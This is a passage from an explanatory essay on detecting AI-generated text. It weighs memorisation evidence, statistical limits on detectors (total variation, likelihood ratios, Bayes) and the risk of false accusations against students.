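A high probability might come from predictable prose rather than memorization. To check, Cooper and colleagues ran their measure on four books that came out in 2025, after the developers had trained all the models. No passage unique to these books reached the 0.1% threshold. The most likely of about 62,000 passages in Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, excluding the copyright notice, had a probability of only about $10^{-16}$ under Llama 3.1 70B, even with the preceding 800 tokens as the prompt.

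The few passages that did reach the threshold came from older sources. The memoir *Careless People* opens with a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, which Llama 3.1 70B completes with a probability of 2.8%. The researchers also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft trained without whole copyrighted books. Its high scores came from boilerplate and much-quoted text, including a Bible verse and a speech by Barack Obama, and the researchers found every such quotation on several websites.

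Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from articles that appeared later. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, it did so for 0.74% of the training passages and only one new passage, whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

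The comparison with unseen text also shows when a match comes from the prompt. When the researchers asked a chatbot version of the same model to repeat 50-token passages, it exactly copied 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of the new ones, so repeating a passage correctly isn't evidence that the model memorized it.

To test for memorisation of whole books, the researchers compared a novel in the training data with a later book by the same author. They removed quotations from the later book and used the probability of its most probable remaining passage as the threshold for memorisation. For Llama 3.1 70B, this threshold was between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the author. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, although it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. At a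 thousand tries per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$.

A passage can be far too improbable ever to appear in a model's output and still show signs that the model memorized it, because comparable prose the model hasn't seen is even less probable. The evidence is weakest just above the threshold, which is based on the highest score from a single book and has no known error rate. Some authors also have no later book to use for comparison. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, for example, so a researcher would have to compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with other people's mysteries.

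### Why "it could produce anything" is a poor answer

Even if a model can produce any text, it can still matter that it can produce a particular book, depending on how much of the work the user has to do. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) shows this by comparing a model to Microsoft Word. Word can produce all seven *Harry Potter* books, but nobody would say that it contains them, because the user has to type them in. At the other extreme is a file on a disk, where the user only has to give the file's name to get the whole text.

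Llama 3.1 70B can produce 304 pages of *Harry Potter* from a prompt of a few characters, which makes it much like a file containing the book. When it was given the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a different story, though it did supply the hero's name, which was not in the prompt. For that book, the model is closer to Microsoft Word, which can produce the text only if someone types it in. The claim that the model could produce any text is equally true of both books, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

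Even a short prompt can supply most of the output. Cooper and colleagues searched for a prompt that would make Llama 2 13B very likely to produce a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson. He made the remark in 2026, long after Meta had trained the model. The prompt they found was 22 tokens long and contained several words of the remark.

Lemley and Cooper are less sure about a passage that appears once in a thousand tries. They lean towards saying that a model holds no copy in the legal sense if getting the text takes thousands of attempts. They argue that the other 999 outputs are not already stored in the model, so it is odd to say that the one matching output is. But they acknowledge that the passage clearly stands out if it has a probability of one in 1,000 and each alternative has one in 100 million. In that case, a decoding rule without randomness might produce it every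 time.

Courts have also reached different conclusions, on different evidence. In November 2025 a Munich court found that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. The English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

### Where a highly probable text came from

When a model writes out a long human text with high probability, the best explanation is that it learned the text from a human source. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because even 50 tokens of an unseen novel are extremely improbable. The prompt does not explain it either, because a few opening characters cannot contain the information in 304 pages. General knowledge of English is also not enough. As Lemley and Cooper note, a sentence that begins "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley" has many plausible continuations, and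 nothing about English makes J. K. Rowling's more likely than the others.

Some researchers object that models can complete passages word for word even when the exact passages were not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that these researchers overlooked near-copies in the training data. Whether the data contained an exact copy or a near-copy hardly matters for the question of origin, because both come from the human author.

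A text can be highly probable under a model even though a person wrote it. Much of *Harry Potter* is extremely probable under Llama 3.1 70B because Meta trained the model on Rowling's text. A detector that looked only at the model's probabilities would mistake her prose for the model's.

The order of events is harder to establish for newer texts. A high probability may show that a text was in the training data, but not who wrote it, because developers can also train models on chatbot-written text. If a model's training data includes the published version of "The Serpent in the Grove", the model may give the story a high probability whether Nazir or a chatbot wrote it.

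## The view that text alone can never settle authorship

On this view, text alone can never settle authorship because a finished text is a string of characters with no record of how it came about. A capable model can produce practically any such string, and so can a person. Either could have written the odd simile or overly tidy paragraph that makes a reader suspicious. A better detector doesn't help, because it has only the same string to examine. Silva (2026) argues in *AI Learned to Write Like You. Detection Is Mathematically Impossible* that unless the model cooperates, for example by leaving a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words), "the text itself contains no provable evidence of its origin".

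### Two claims with different premises

The argument is that the words of a text can't prove whether a person or a model wrote it, because either could have produced them. A writer like Nazir therefore can't clear himself by pointing to his sentences, and his accusers can't use those sentences to prove that a machine wrote them.

The softmax's positive probabilities support only the first claim, because they concern what models can write. The second claim needs a premise about what people can write, and that premise is false for some texts. Someone typing 40 words a minute, day and night for 80 years, would produce about 1.7 billion words, so no single person could have typed a text of two billion words.

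The premise that a person could have written the text is much safer for texts of ordinary length. Goedecke, in *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated*, argues that because models learn from human writing, anything they generate is "by definition" the kind of thing a human could have written. Training does make a model's output resemble human writing, but not by definition, and a model also gives a little probability to continuations that nobody would choose. A simpler defence is that anyone who can type can type any string of reasonable length, if only by copying it. But if copying counts, "a person could have written it" means as little as "a model could have written it" does when the user has asked the model to repeat a sentence.

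Both claims are about the words alone. According to The Washington Post's *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That’s a Big Problem For Teachers*, one detector attributed the opening of the US Constitution to AI. We know people wrote it because it dates from 1787. The words don't prove this, since a present-day model can reproduce them.

### What certainty would take

Bayes' theorem shows what it would take to be certain. Let $\pi_M$ and $\pi_H$ be the probabilities, before anyone has read the text, that a machine or a person wrote it. After reading text *x*, the probability that a machine wrote it is

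$$\Pr(M \mid x) = \frac{\pi_M P_M(x)}{\pi_M P_M(x) + \pi_H P_H(x)}$$

In the example of the four endings, suppose the two sources are equally likely at the start. If the sentence ends with "hill", the probability that the machine wrote it is then 0.662 / (0.662 + 0.40), or about 0.62. If it ends with "sink", the probability is about 0.04.

The result can equal exactly 1 only if the second term in the denominator is zero. If a human author was possible at the start, this means that $P_H(x)$ is zero while $P_M(x)$ is not, so no human could have written the text. Schnell stresses that it isn't enough for the text to be unusually polished or much more probable under the machine. If it is a million times as probable under the machine, the formula gives 0.999999. Schnell calls it "an audacious claim" to give ordinary prose a human probability of zero. If both sources give the text zero probability,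 the formula has no answer, and someone has described the sources wrongly.

We could be certain from the text alone that a person wrote it only if a model had zero probability of producing it, and a model that draws from its full list of tokens never assigns a text zero probability. We are certain that people wrote the Constitution because its date makes $\pi_M$, the prior probability that a machine wrote it, zero, however likely a model would be to produce the same words.

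### The error that no detector can avoid

Most people who use a detector would settle for less than certainty, so it matters how often the best possible detector is wrong. Schnell works this out for a detector that knows both distributions exactly, again with even odds at the start. Its best policy is the standard rule of naming the more probable source. It is then wrong whenever the other source wrote the text, so each text adds half of the smaller probability to the error:

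$$\text{lowest error} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x \min\{P_H(x), P_M(x)\}$$

The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus half of their difference. Each distribution adds up to one, so the halved sums add up to one, and the halved differences add up to the total variation distance. Therefore

$$\text{lowest error} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_M)\right]$$

For the four endings, the smaller probabilities are 0.40, 0.244, 0.090 and 0.0045. Half their sum is about 0.37, which agrees with a distance of 0.26. No method can do better on this sentence, however much computing power or training data it has.

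*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* gives a version that doesn't depend on even odds, based on a result by the statistician Lucien Le Cam. For any detector, the false-positive rate plus the share of machine texts it misses is at least 1 − TV. The rule that flags only "hill" has a false-positive rate of 0.40 and misses 0.34 of the machine's sentences. The sum is 0.74, which is exactly this minimum.

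The error can be zero only if the distance is 1, so if even one text has a positive probability under both sources, some error remains. This is the strongest result in favour of the view, and it holds for every detector that sees only the text.

### A limit on the whole range of thresholds

Most detectors give each text a score and flag those above a threshold. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

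In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Vinu Sadasivan, Soheil Feizi and colleagues derive a limit on this area from the definition of total variation distance. Applied to the collection of texts that a detector flags, the definition means that the detection rate (TPR) can exceed the false-positive rate (FPR) by at most TV:

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{TV}$$

On the plot, the curve has to stay on or below a line that starts at height TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area above this line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

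$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

With a distance of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. With a distance of 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405, or 0.995.

| Distance (TV) | Lowest error at even odds | Highest AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.68 | 21% |
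| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.99995 | 100% |

A detector can catch more than 90% of machine-written essays while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of human ones only if the distance between the distributions of human and machine essays is above 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that even a fairly small overlap between the distributions makes this accuracy impossible.

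A real detector may fall well short of these limits. For the four endings, the AUROC limit is 0.73, but the best detector reaches only 0.66. The difference is larger at low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a maximum detection rate of 27%, but the best detector catches only 1.7% of the machine's sentences, by flagging "hill" one time in 40.

Sadasivan and colleagues construct a case in which a detector reaches the limit on the AUROC. In that case, every text that the machine is more likely to produce than people are is one that no person ever writes. If people can write any text, as the second claim requires, no detector reaches the limit, except in the trivial case where people and the machine are equally likely to produce each text.

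The AUROC is also an average, so a detector with a low value may still classify some texts reliably. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, compares two hypothetical detectors. One recognises 1% of machine-written texts perfectly and guesses on the rest. The other is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Both have the same overall accuracy, but the first is very useful for a few texts, while the second is practically useless.

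### Are the two sources close?

The formulas limit detection severely only when the distance is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models will reduce it, and they support this with experiments on artificial data and on GPT-2. Rewriting machine text may also reduce it. In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated rewriting can move the distribution of machine text arbitrarily close to a human one. The acceptable rewrites must form a finite, connected set, and enough samples of the human writing must exist. In addition, either one shared parameter must describe human writing, or a suitable rewriting rule must leave the distribution of human writing unchanged. They report no experiments to test these assumptions, and they note that the guarantees can weaken as texts get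 longer.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that the distance is already almost 1, because the random seed limits how many texts a program can produce from one prompt, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of them independently. The two distributions would then barely overlap, and the AUROC limit would be close to 1, too high to be useful.

Sadasivan and colleagues accept that a near-perfect detector then exists in theory, but reply that nobody could run it. Without the seed, the detector would have to distinguish the output of a good random-number generator from true randomness. Researchers believe that no program can do this for generators of cryptographic quality in a reasonable time with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The AUROC limit therefore still holds for practical detectors, apart from a tiny correction. But the reply weakens Silva's version of the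 view, because it allows that a text may contain nearly conclusive evidence of its origin that nobody can extract.

### Many human writers

The two-source picture treats human writing as a single distribution. Schnell objects that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language can't plausibly all be samples from one stable source. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) turns this objection into a stronger argument against detection, one that would hold even if models stopped improving.

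A university that marks an anonymous essay doesn't know how that student writes. Suppose that for a share *s* of students, the distance between their writing and the machine's is at most $\delta$, and that the detector catches a share $\beta$ of machine-written essays. By the inequality that Sadasivan and colleagues use, the false-positive rate for each of these students is at least $\beta - \delta$, so the average over all students is at least $s(\beta - \delta)$. In Garland's illustration, 10% of students are within a distance of 0.05 and the detector catches 80% of machine-written essays. The average false-positive rate is at least 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5%, which is 750 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays.

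Conversely, if the university caps the false-positive rate at 1% for every student, and the closest student is at a distance of 0.05 from the machine, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays.

Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and 0.05 looks too small for an individual student. Garland defends distances below 0.1 by citing estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for human writing as a whole and treating them as an upper limit for the students closest to the machine. But the pooled writing of several people can be closer to the machine's than any one person's writing is. Suppose one student always ends a sentence with "hill", another always ends it with "bay", and the machine uses each half the time. The students' pooled writing matches the machine's exactly, but each student is at a distance of 0.5. Garland's appendix proves that the pooled distance can never exceed the average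 of the individual distances.

A version for groups avoids this problem. For any group of students, such as those writing in a second language, the average false-positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the distance between the group's *pooled* writing and the machine's. If that distance were 0.3, a detector that caught 80% of machine essays would wrongly flag at least half of the group's essays. The argument then depends on a distance that researchers could try to estimate, although Garland warns that this is hard to do well.

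### From "never perfect" to "impossible"

Some versions of this view are much stronger than others, and the stronger ones require more overlap. The statistician Ambuj Tewari, who helped develop the attribution tests of Radvand and colleagues, makes the modest claim that detection tools "will never be perfect" (Tewari 2025), which follows from any overlap at all. Goedecke says that detectors cannot *prove* machine origin, but he finds them impressive and useful. He thinks a fairly simple one might catch 90% of the people who use chatbots to write their essays, and that the best tools can identify a text as "extremely likely" to be machine-written.

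Feizi went further in 2023, telling The Washington Post that "we won't be able to reliably tell" whether a person or a machine wrote a document. That claim requires either a large overlap between the distributions of human and machine text or a very strict standard for detectors. He had both in mind, saying that the two distributions were converging and proposing that a detector for student work should wrongly flag no more than 0.01% of human texts. His later position sounds milder. *Feizi Interviewed by CBS on AI Text Detectors* (2025), from his research institute, TRAILS, summarises it as a warning that current tools are often unreliable and call for caution in high-stakes cases.

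*The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text* describes detection from the text alone as workable for now, but predicts that it will "ultimately become infeasible" as models improve. The survey presents this prediction as its authors' opinion.

The linguist Mark Liberman used the strongest wording in the headline of his Language Log post, *It's impossible to detect LLM-created text* (2023), but the post itself argues from experience. It cites false accusations, bias against non-native writers, and an example in which asking the model for more literary language was enough to evade a detector. Liberman expected an arms race between models and detectors, and thought the detectors had been losing badly from the start.

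These failures show that the detectors of 2023 were poor, but they don't prove that a good one is impossible. Garland explains that a success would be more informative. When human and machine texts are equally common, the formula for the lowest error implies that the distance is at least twice a detector's accuracy, minus one. If a detector is right 99% of the time, the distance must be at least 0.98, so the overlap is small. If a detector is right only half the time, either the overlap is large or the detector is bad.

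### An uncertainty principle for authorship?

Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, tries to show that detection has a limit like the one Werner Heisenberg found in quantum mechanics. The paper combines standard statistics with this analogy, and the two need to be assessed separately.

The statistical part begins with the formula for the lowest error and adds Pinsker's inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_M) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_H \,\|\, P_M)}$$

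The quantity on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over human texts of the logarithm of $P_H(x)/P_M(x)$. If it is 0.02, the distance is at most 0.1, and even the best detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. Training a model on human text reduces this divergence, because the average training penalty equals the divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the model. Ganie concludes that as models grow, the divergence approaches zero and detection becomes no better than guessing.

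The inequality is correct, but the conclusion depends on the divergence for whole texts becoming tiny, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. The divergences for successive tokens add up. If they average only 0.01 per token, a text of 500 tokens has a divergence of 5. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 1.58 on the distance, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. For the inequality to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 for a text of this length, the average divergence per token would have to be 0.00004 or less.

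Truncation causes a worse problem because it can make the divergence infinite. This happens if a system gives zero probability to even one text that people sometimes write. With a fixed prompt and a setting such as *k* = 40, a system probably gives zero probability to most long human texts.

Developers also train chatbots to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, not only to imitate people. Goedecke suggests that this further training pushes different companies' models towards a similar tone. A more capable chatbot may therefore be no closer to human writing. Ganie's result holds if machine text converges to human text, but the paper doesn't establish that it will.

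The analogy is much weaker. Heisenberg's principle says that the uncertainty in a particle's position, multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum, is never less than a fixed amount. Physicists derive it from the mathematics of quantum states. Ganie proposes a similar rule for text:

$$\Delta C \cdot \Delta S \gtrsim \mathcal{K}$$

Here $\Delta C$ is the uncertainty about how faithfully a text conveys its content, $\Delta S$ is the variability of its style, and $\mathcal{K}$ is a lower limit set by the diversity of language. Ganie posits this rule without deriving it. The paper gives no procedure for measuring either quantity and no value for $\mathcal{K}$, so no experiment could contradict the rule.

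Ganie also compares detection to a measurement that disturbs a particle, because developers may alter later models to avoid detection. That would affect other texts, but running a detector on an essay doesn't change the essay. The paper also likens the model's list of probabilities to a quantum state that collapses when the program picks a token, though the same description would fit a die before it lands. Ganie grants that text is not literally quantum, and the statistical argument gains nothing from the analogy.

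### How small the overlap can be

The results above rule out a detector that never makes a mistake, because the two sources overlap. They don't establish how often the best detector is wrong, which depends on the size of the overlap. Suppose a sentence has only two possible endings. The machine writes "hill" with probability 0.9999 and "sink" with probability 0.0001, and people do the reverse. Either source could have written either ending, so nobody can prove who wrote the sentence, however good the detector is. But the distance between the sources is 0.9998, so the best detector is wrong only once in 10,000 sentences. If it flags "hill", it catches 99.99% of the machine's sentences and wrongly flags 0.01% of the human ones, which meets the standard that Feizi called impossible in 2023.

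Detection may be possible even when the distance between human and machine text is small. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* argues that differences too slight to show in one sample can add up over many. Knowing that people and machines can write the same texts doesn't tell us whether real essays are like this example or like the four endings, where the best detector is wrong 37% of the time.

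## The view that text alone can be strong evidence

Evidence of who wrote a text is never certain. People forge signatures, witnesses lie, and a student can type out a chatbot's essay slowly enough to leave a convincing draft history. Editors, judges and historians still attribute documents by asking how much better one explanation fits the evidence than another. On this view, the words of a text should be weighed in the same way. Schnell argues that certainty is out of reach for ordinary prose, but grants that a likelihood ratio far from one can be "powerful evidence".

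By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a machine wrote a text are the odds before reading it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If one essay in 100 is machine-written, the odds start at 1 to 99. A text that is 1,000 times as probable under the machine as under a human writer raises them to about 10 to 1, and one that is a million times as probable raises them to about 10,000 to 1.

### Why the likelihood ratio is the best test

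In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no test for telling two known sources apart can beat the likelihood ratio. Among all tests that stay within a given false-positive rate, the one that flags the texts with the highest ratios of machine to human probability has the highest detection rate.

Flagging a text adds its probability under the human source to the false-positive rate and its probability under the machine to the detection rate. The ratio of the second probability to the first is the detection gained per unit of false positives, so the best plan is to flag the texts with the highest ratios first and continue until the false-positive rate reaches its limit. In the example of the four endings, with a limit of 0.40, flagging only "hill" gives a detection rate of 0.66, while flagging "bay" and "sink" instead gives only 0.25. When both distributions are known,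 the ratio already takes account of rhythm, vocabulary and punctuation, so a detector gains nothing by also looking at these.

*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions, the same ratio is also the best test of whether a model was trained on a text. In the paper's experiments, a detector called Binoculars outperformed the methods designed to find training data. A high score can therefore mean either that the model wrote the text or that it was trained on it, which may be why a detector attributed the opening of the US Constitution to AI.

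### How small advantages add up

The logarithm of the ratio for a whole text is a sum with one term for each token:

$$\log\frac{P_M(x)}{P_H(x)} = \sum_{t} \log \frac{p_M(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})}{p_H(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})}$$

Suppose that in machine-written text these terms average 0.05 nats, where a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm. A typical token is about 5% more probable under the machine than under the human. If the two sources were equally likely at the start, 20 tokens add up to 1 nat and give odds of *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, in favor of the machine. Over 400 tokens the total is 20 nats, and the odds are about 5 × 10⁸ to 1.

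| Tokens | Average total (nats) | Odds at that total | Machine texts that look more human | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 24% | 18% |
| 100 | 5 | 148 to 1 | 6% | 80% |
| 200 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 1.3% | 98% |
| 400 | 20 | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 | 0.08% | 99.997% |

The last two columns account for chance, because some tokens look more human even when the machine wrote the text. The calculation assumes the terms are small and independent, so their total follows a bell curve whose variance is about twice its average. At 20 tokens, the length of an ordinary sentence, this random variation is larger than the machine's average advantage. Almost a quarter of the machine's sentences would look more human than machine-written, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human sentences would catch fewer than a fifth of the machine's. A single simile, such as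 the one about the sink, is therefore rarely strong evidence of who wrote the text.

The example assumes that the examiner knows the exact probability of each token under both sources. Errors in these probabilities add up in the same way as evidence. If the examiner's figures for the human writer are about 5% too low at every token, the calculation will give odds of 5 × 10⁸ to 1 against the human writer for a 400-token text that both sources were equally likely to write.

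It also assumes that the examiner knows the prompt. Here the loss has a limit. Suppose that one user in a million gives the prompt that produced the text. The text's average probability over all users is then at least a millionth of its probability after that prompt, so ignorance of the prompt costs at most 13.8 nats. At 0.05 nats per token, another 276 tokens make up for it. (In practice, nobody can compute the average over all prompts, so a detector may lose more than this.)

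Finally, the example works only if evidence for one source builds at a steady rate as the text gets longer. But boilerplate that both sources would write in the same words adds no evidence about who wrote it, however long it is.

### How fast the errors fall

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, connect the speed of this process to the standard measure of a language model's quality. They hold the false-positive rate fixed and ask how often the best test misses a machine text of *n* tokens. If the tokens are independent, the share of missed texts falls roughly as

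$$\beta_n \approx e^{-n\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_H \,\|\, P_M)}$$

The divergence in the exponent is the model's average training penalty on human text minus the entropy of human writing, which is the lowest average penalty any model could reach. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

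Suppose a perfect model of human writing would have a perplexity of 18 and a real model has a perplexity of 20. The divergence is then log(20/18), or about 0.105 nats per token. If a better model reaches 19, the divergence drops to 0.054, and a detector needs about twice as much text to reach the same miss rate. Ganie used the same connection to argue that detection must fail as models improve. But as long as any gap in perplexity remains, a better model only increases the amount of text the detector needs.

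Nobody knows the entropy of human writing, so this formula can't predict the miss rate of a real detector. Varshney and colleagues extend it to sources whose long-run averages converge, and they regard independent tokens as a best case for the detector. They also try to bound the divergence for language models in general, but that result depends on an inequality they only conjecture.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* starts from the total variation distance instead. If the distance between the sources is $\delta$ for one sample, such as a sentence or a social media post, the number of independent samples the best detector needs grows as $1/\delta^2$, so halving the distance quadruples the number.

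The square arises because the expected difference grows in proportion to the number of posts, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose that 55% of a bot's posts contain an exclamation mark, compared with 45% of a person's, and that the posts are otherwise alike. The distance for one post is 0.10. In 100 posts, the bot will use an exclamation mark in about 55 and the person in about 45, but chance moves either count by about five. With four times as many posts, the expected difference grows from 10 to 40, while the chance variation only doubles.

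| Posts from the same account | Distance | Lowest error at even odds | Highest AUROC the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 45% | 0.595 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 16% | 0.95 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 2.2% | 0.999 |
| 900 | 0.997 | 0.13% | 0.999997 |

The last column uses the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues, which many readers took as proof that detection is impossible. The bound holds in every row, but its distance must be measured over all the text the detector is given. That distance is 0.10 for one post, which makes detection nearly hopeless, but 0.997 for 900 posts. The "impossible" and "possible" results are therefore consistent, as Schnell also points out.

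Telling some pairs of sources apart takes far fewer than $1/\delta^2$ samples. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025) prove in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* that when none of the machine's text is human-like, the distance for *n* independent samples lies between $1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$ and $1 - (1-\delta)^n$. The upper limit describes a bot that writes something no person would in 10% of its posts, perhaps a particular phrase, and otherwise posts just what people do. One such phrase is enough to identify the bot, and 44 posts give a 99% chance of seeing one.

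*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* supports the theory with experiments on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages from the same source together instead of one. The paper also estimates that the best possible AUROC rises from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences. The six-word estimate is probably too high, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of 500 passages, so even two sets of human-written articles would seem to have almost nothing in common.

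### Sentences in one essay are not independent

The main objection is that the sentences in an essay are not independent samples, because they share a subject, a writer and often phrasing. If a writer says the same thing five times, a detector that counts five pieces of evidence overstates the strength of the evidence. A bot account with 900 posts may come close to providing the many independent samples that the mathematics assumes, but a single student essay does not.

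*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* replies with a second theorem. It divides the text into topics that are independent of each other, where topic *j* has $c_j$ sentences and $\rho_j$ measures how strongly they depend on one another. To reach an AUROC of *a*, the number of sentences must grow at least as fast as

$$A + B + \sqrt{AB}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-a}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_j (c_j - 1)\,\rho_j$$

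*A* is the number of sentences required if they are independent, and *B* is the number added because they are dependent. The paper concludes that detection remains possible at any distance above zero, but *B* grows with the essay. If every topic has five sentences, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, each additional sentence adds 4 to *B*. The number of sentences required may then grow faster than the essay, depending on a constant that the theorem doesn't give. The paper's answer to the objection is therefore weak for closely connected prose.

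A better reply is that the likelihood ratio doesn't require independence, because each term in its logarithm is already conditional on all the earlier words. If a writer repeats a sentence, the repetition is easy to predict under both sources, so its terms are close to zero and add little to the evidence. In text that the machine wrote, the expected value of each term, given everything before it, is a divergence and so can't be negative. The differences between the actual terms and their expected values add up to a martingale, like a gambler's running total in a fair game, and there are good bounds on how far a martingale can stray. The argument does require the machine's choices to keep differing from the human's, given the text so far.

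Longer texts may stop adding much evidence, because "the human" is a mixture of many writers. Suppose that one writer in 1,000 writes exactly as the machine does. The probability that a human would produce any given text is then at least a thousandth of the probability that the machine would, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the machine can never exceed 1,000, even for a text as long as a novel. More words help to rule out the other 999 writers, but not that one. Schnell shows more generally that extra text can't make the best detector worse, but that its error need not approach zero. The case for strong evidence therefore depends on how rare such writers are, which is an empirical question about people.

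### Tests for a named model

Radvand and colleagues turn the martingale argument into two tests, neither of which needs any training examples. Both use the text's log-perplexity, which is its average surprise per token under a model. (The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability.)

One test decides which of two lists contains the model that wrote a text. It computes the text's log-perplexity under every model and picks the list containing the model with the lowest value. With one model on each list, this is the likelihood-ratio test. The test assumes that one of the listed models wrote the text, so it would also attribute a human essay to a model.

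The other test checks whether one particular model, A, wrote the text, and it needs no description of the alternative. It compares the text's log-perplexity under A with A's average entropy, which is the average surprise A's own choices would have in the same contexts. If the two differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, the test attributes the text to A. For the four endings, the machine's choices have an average surprise of 0.86 nats. Human choices average 1.61 nats, mostly because people write "sink" much more often than the machine does. Over many such sentences, the difference between log-perplexity and average entropy settles near zero for machine text and near 0.75 for human text.

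Radvand and colleagues prove that both kinds of error fall exponentially with the length of the text, and that for some pairs of models no test can do better than that. The limit on missed texts needs no assumption about other writers, but the limit on false positives covers only writers whose average surprise under A differs from A's entropy by some minimum amount. It doesn't protect someone whose prose has the same average surprise under A as A's own text.

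The guarantees are also very loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the formula guarantees a miss rate below 1% only for texts of about 165,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. But in the experiments, the detection rate at 1% false positives usually came within two percentage points of its 150-token value after 30 to 150 tokens. Wikipedia-style passages needed more text than news or stories, because facts leave less room for choice. Closely related models were the hardest to tell apart. With four models to choose from, the test missed 10% to 14% of the texts by Llama 3, but at most 4% for Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen.

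These tests need the model's probabilities, or at least many samples from it. In the experiments, the tests were also given the opening words used as the prompt. If the model is unavailable, an examiner can score the text with a different model, as Radvand and colleagues do in a further experiment, but the guarantees no longer apply.

### When part of the text comes from another source

A student may rewrite some of a chatbot's sentences, or paste a few of them into an essay. Even an unedited chatbot text contains sentences that people write in the same words, such as "Thank you for your letter". Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, work out what this costs. If a share $\alpha$ of a machine's text is indistinguishable from human writing, the number of independent sentences needed grows as

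$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\,\delta^2}$$

A share of 20% raises the requirement by about half, a share of 50% quadruples it, and a share of 90% multiplies it by 100. Ordinary dilution therefore slows detection but doesn't prevent it.

A clever editor can stop it. In the model of Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, the machine chooses each token with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. Otherwise an editor, who can see the text so far, puts in any token at all. Let *R* be the largest ratio of machine to human probability that any token reaches in any context, measured against the human writer for whom this maximum is smallest. Li and colleagues prove that no detector can beat guessing, in the worst case, if

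$$\varepsilon \ge 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

Below this boundary, some test drives both errors towards zero as the text gets longer.

The four endings show where the boundary comes from. The largest ratio is 1.66, for "hill", so the boundary is at about 40%. If the machine supplies only 60% of the endings, its share of "hill" falls from 0.66 to 0.40, which is the human share. The editor supplies the other 40% from "bay", "roof" and "sink", bringing each up to its human level. The edited sentences then have the same distribution as the human ones, and no amount of text will separate them. With less editing, "hill" still appears too often, and the excess can be detected with enough text.

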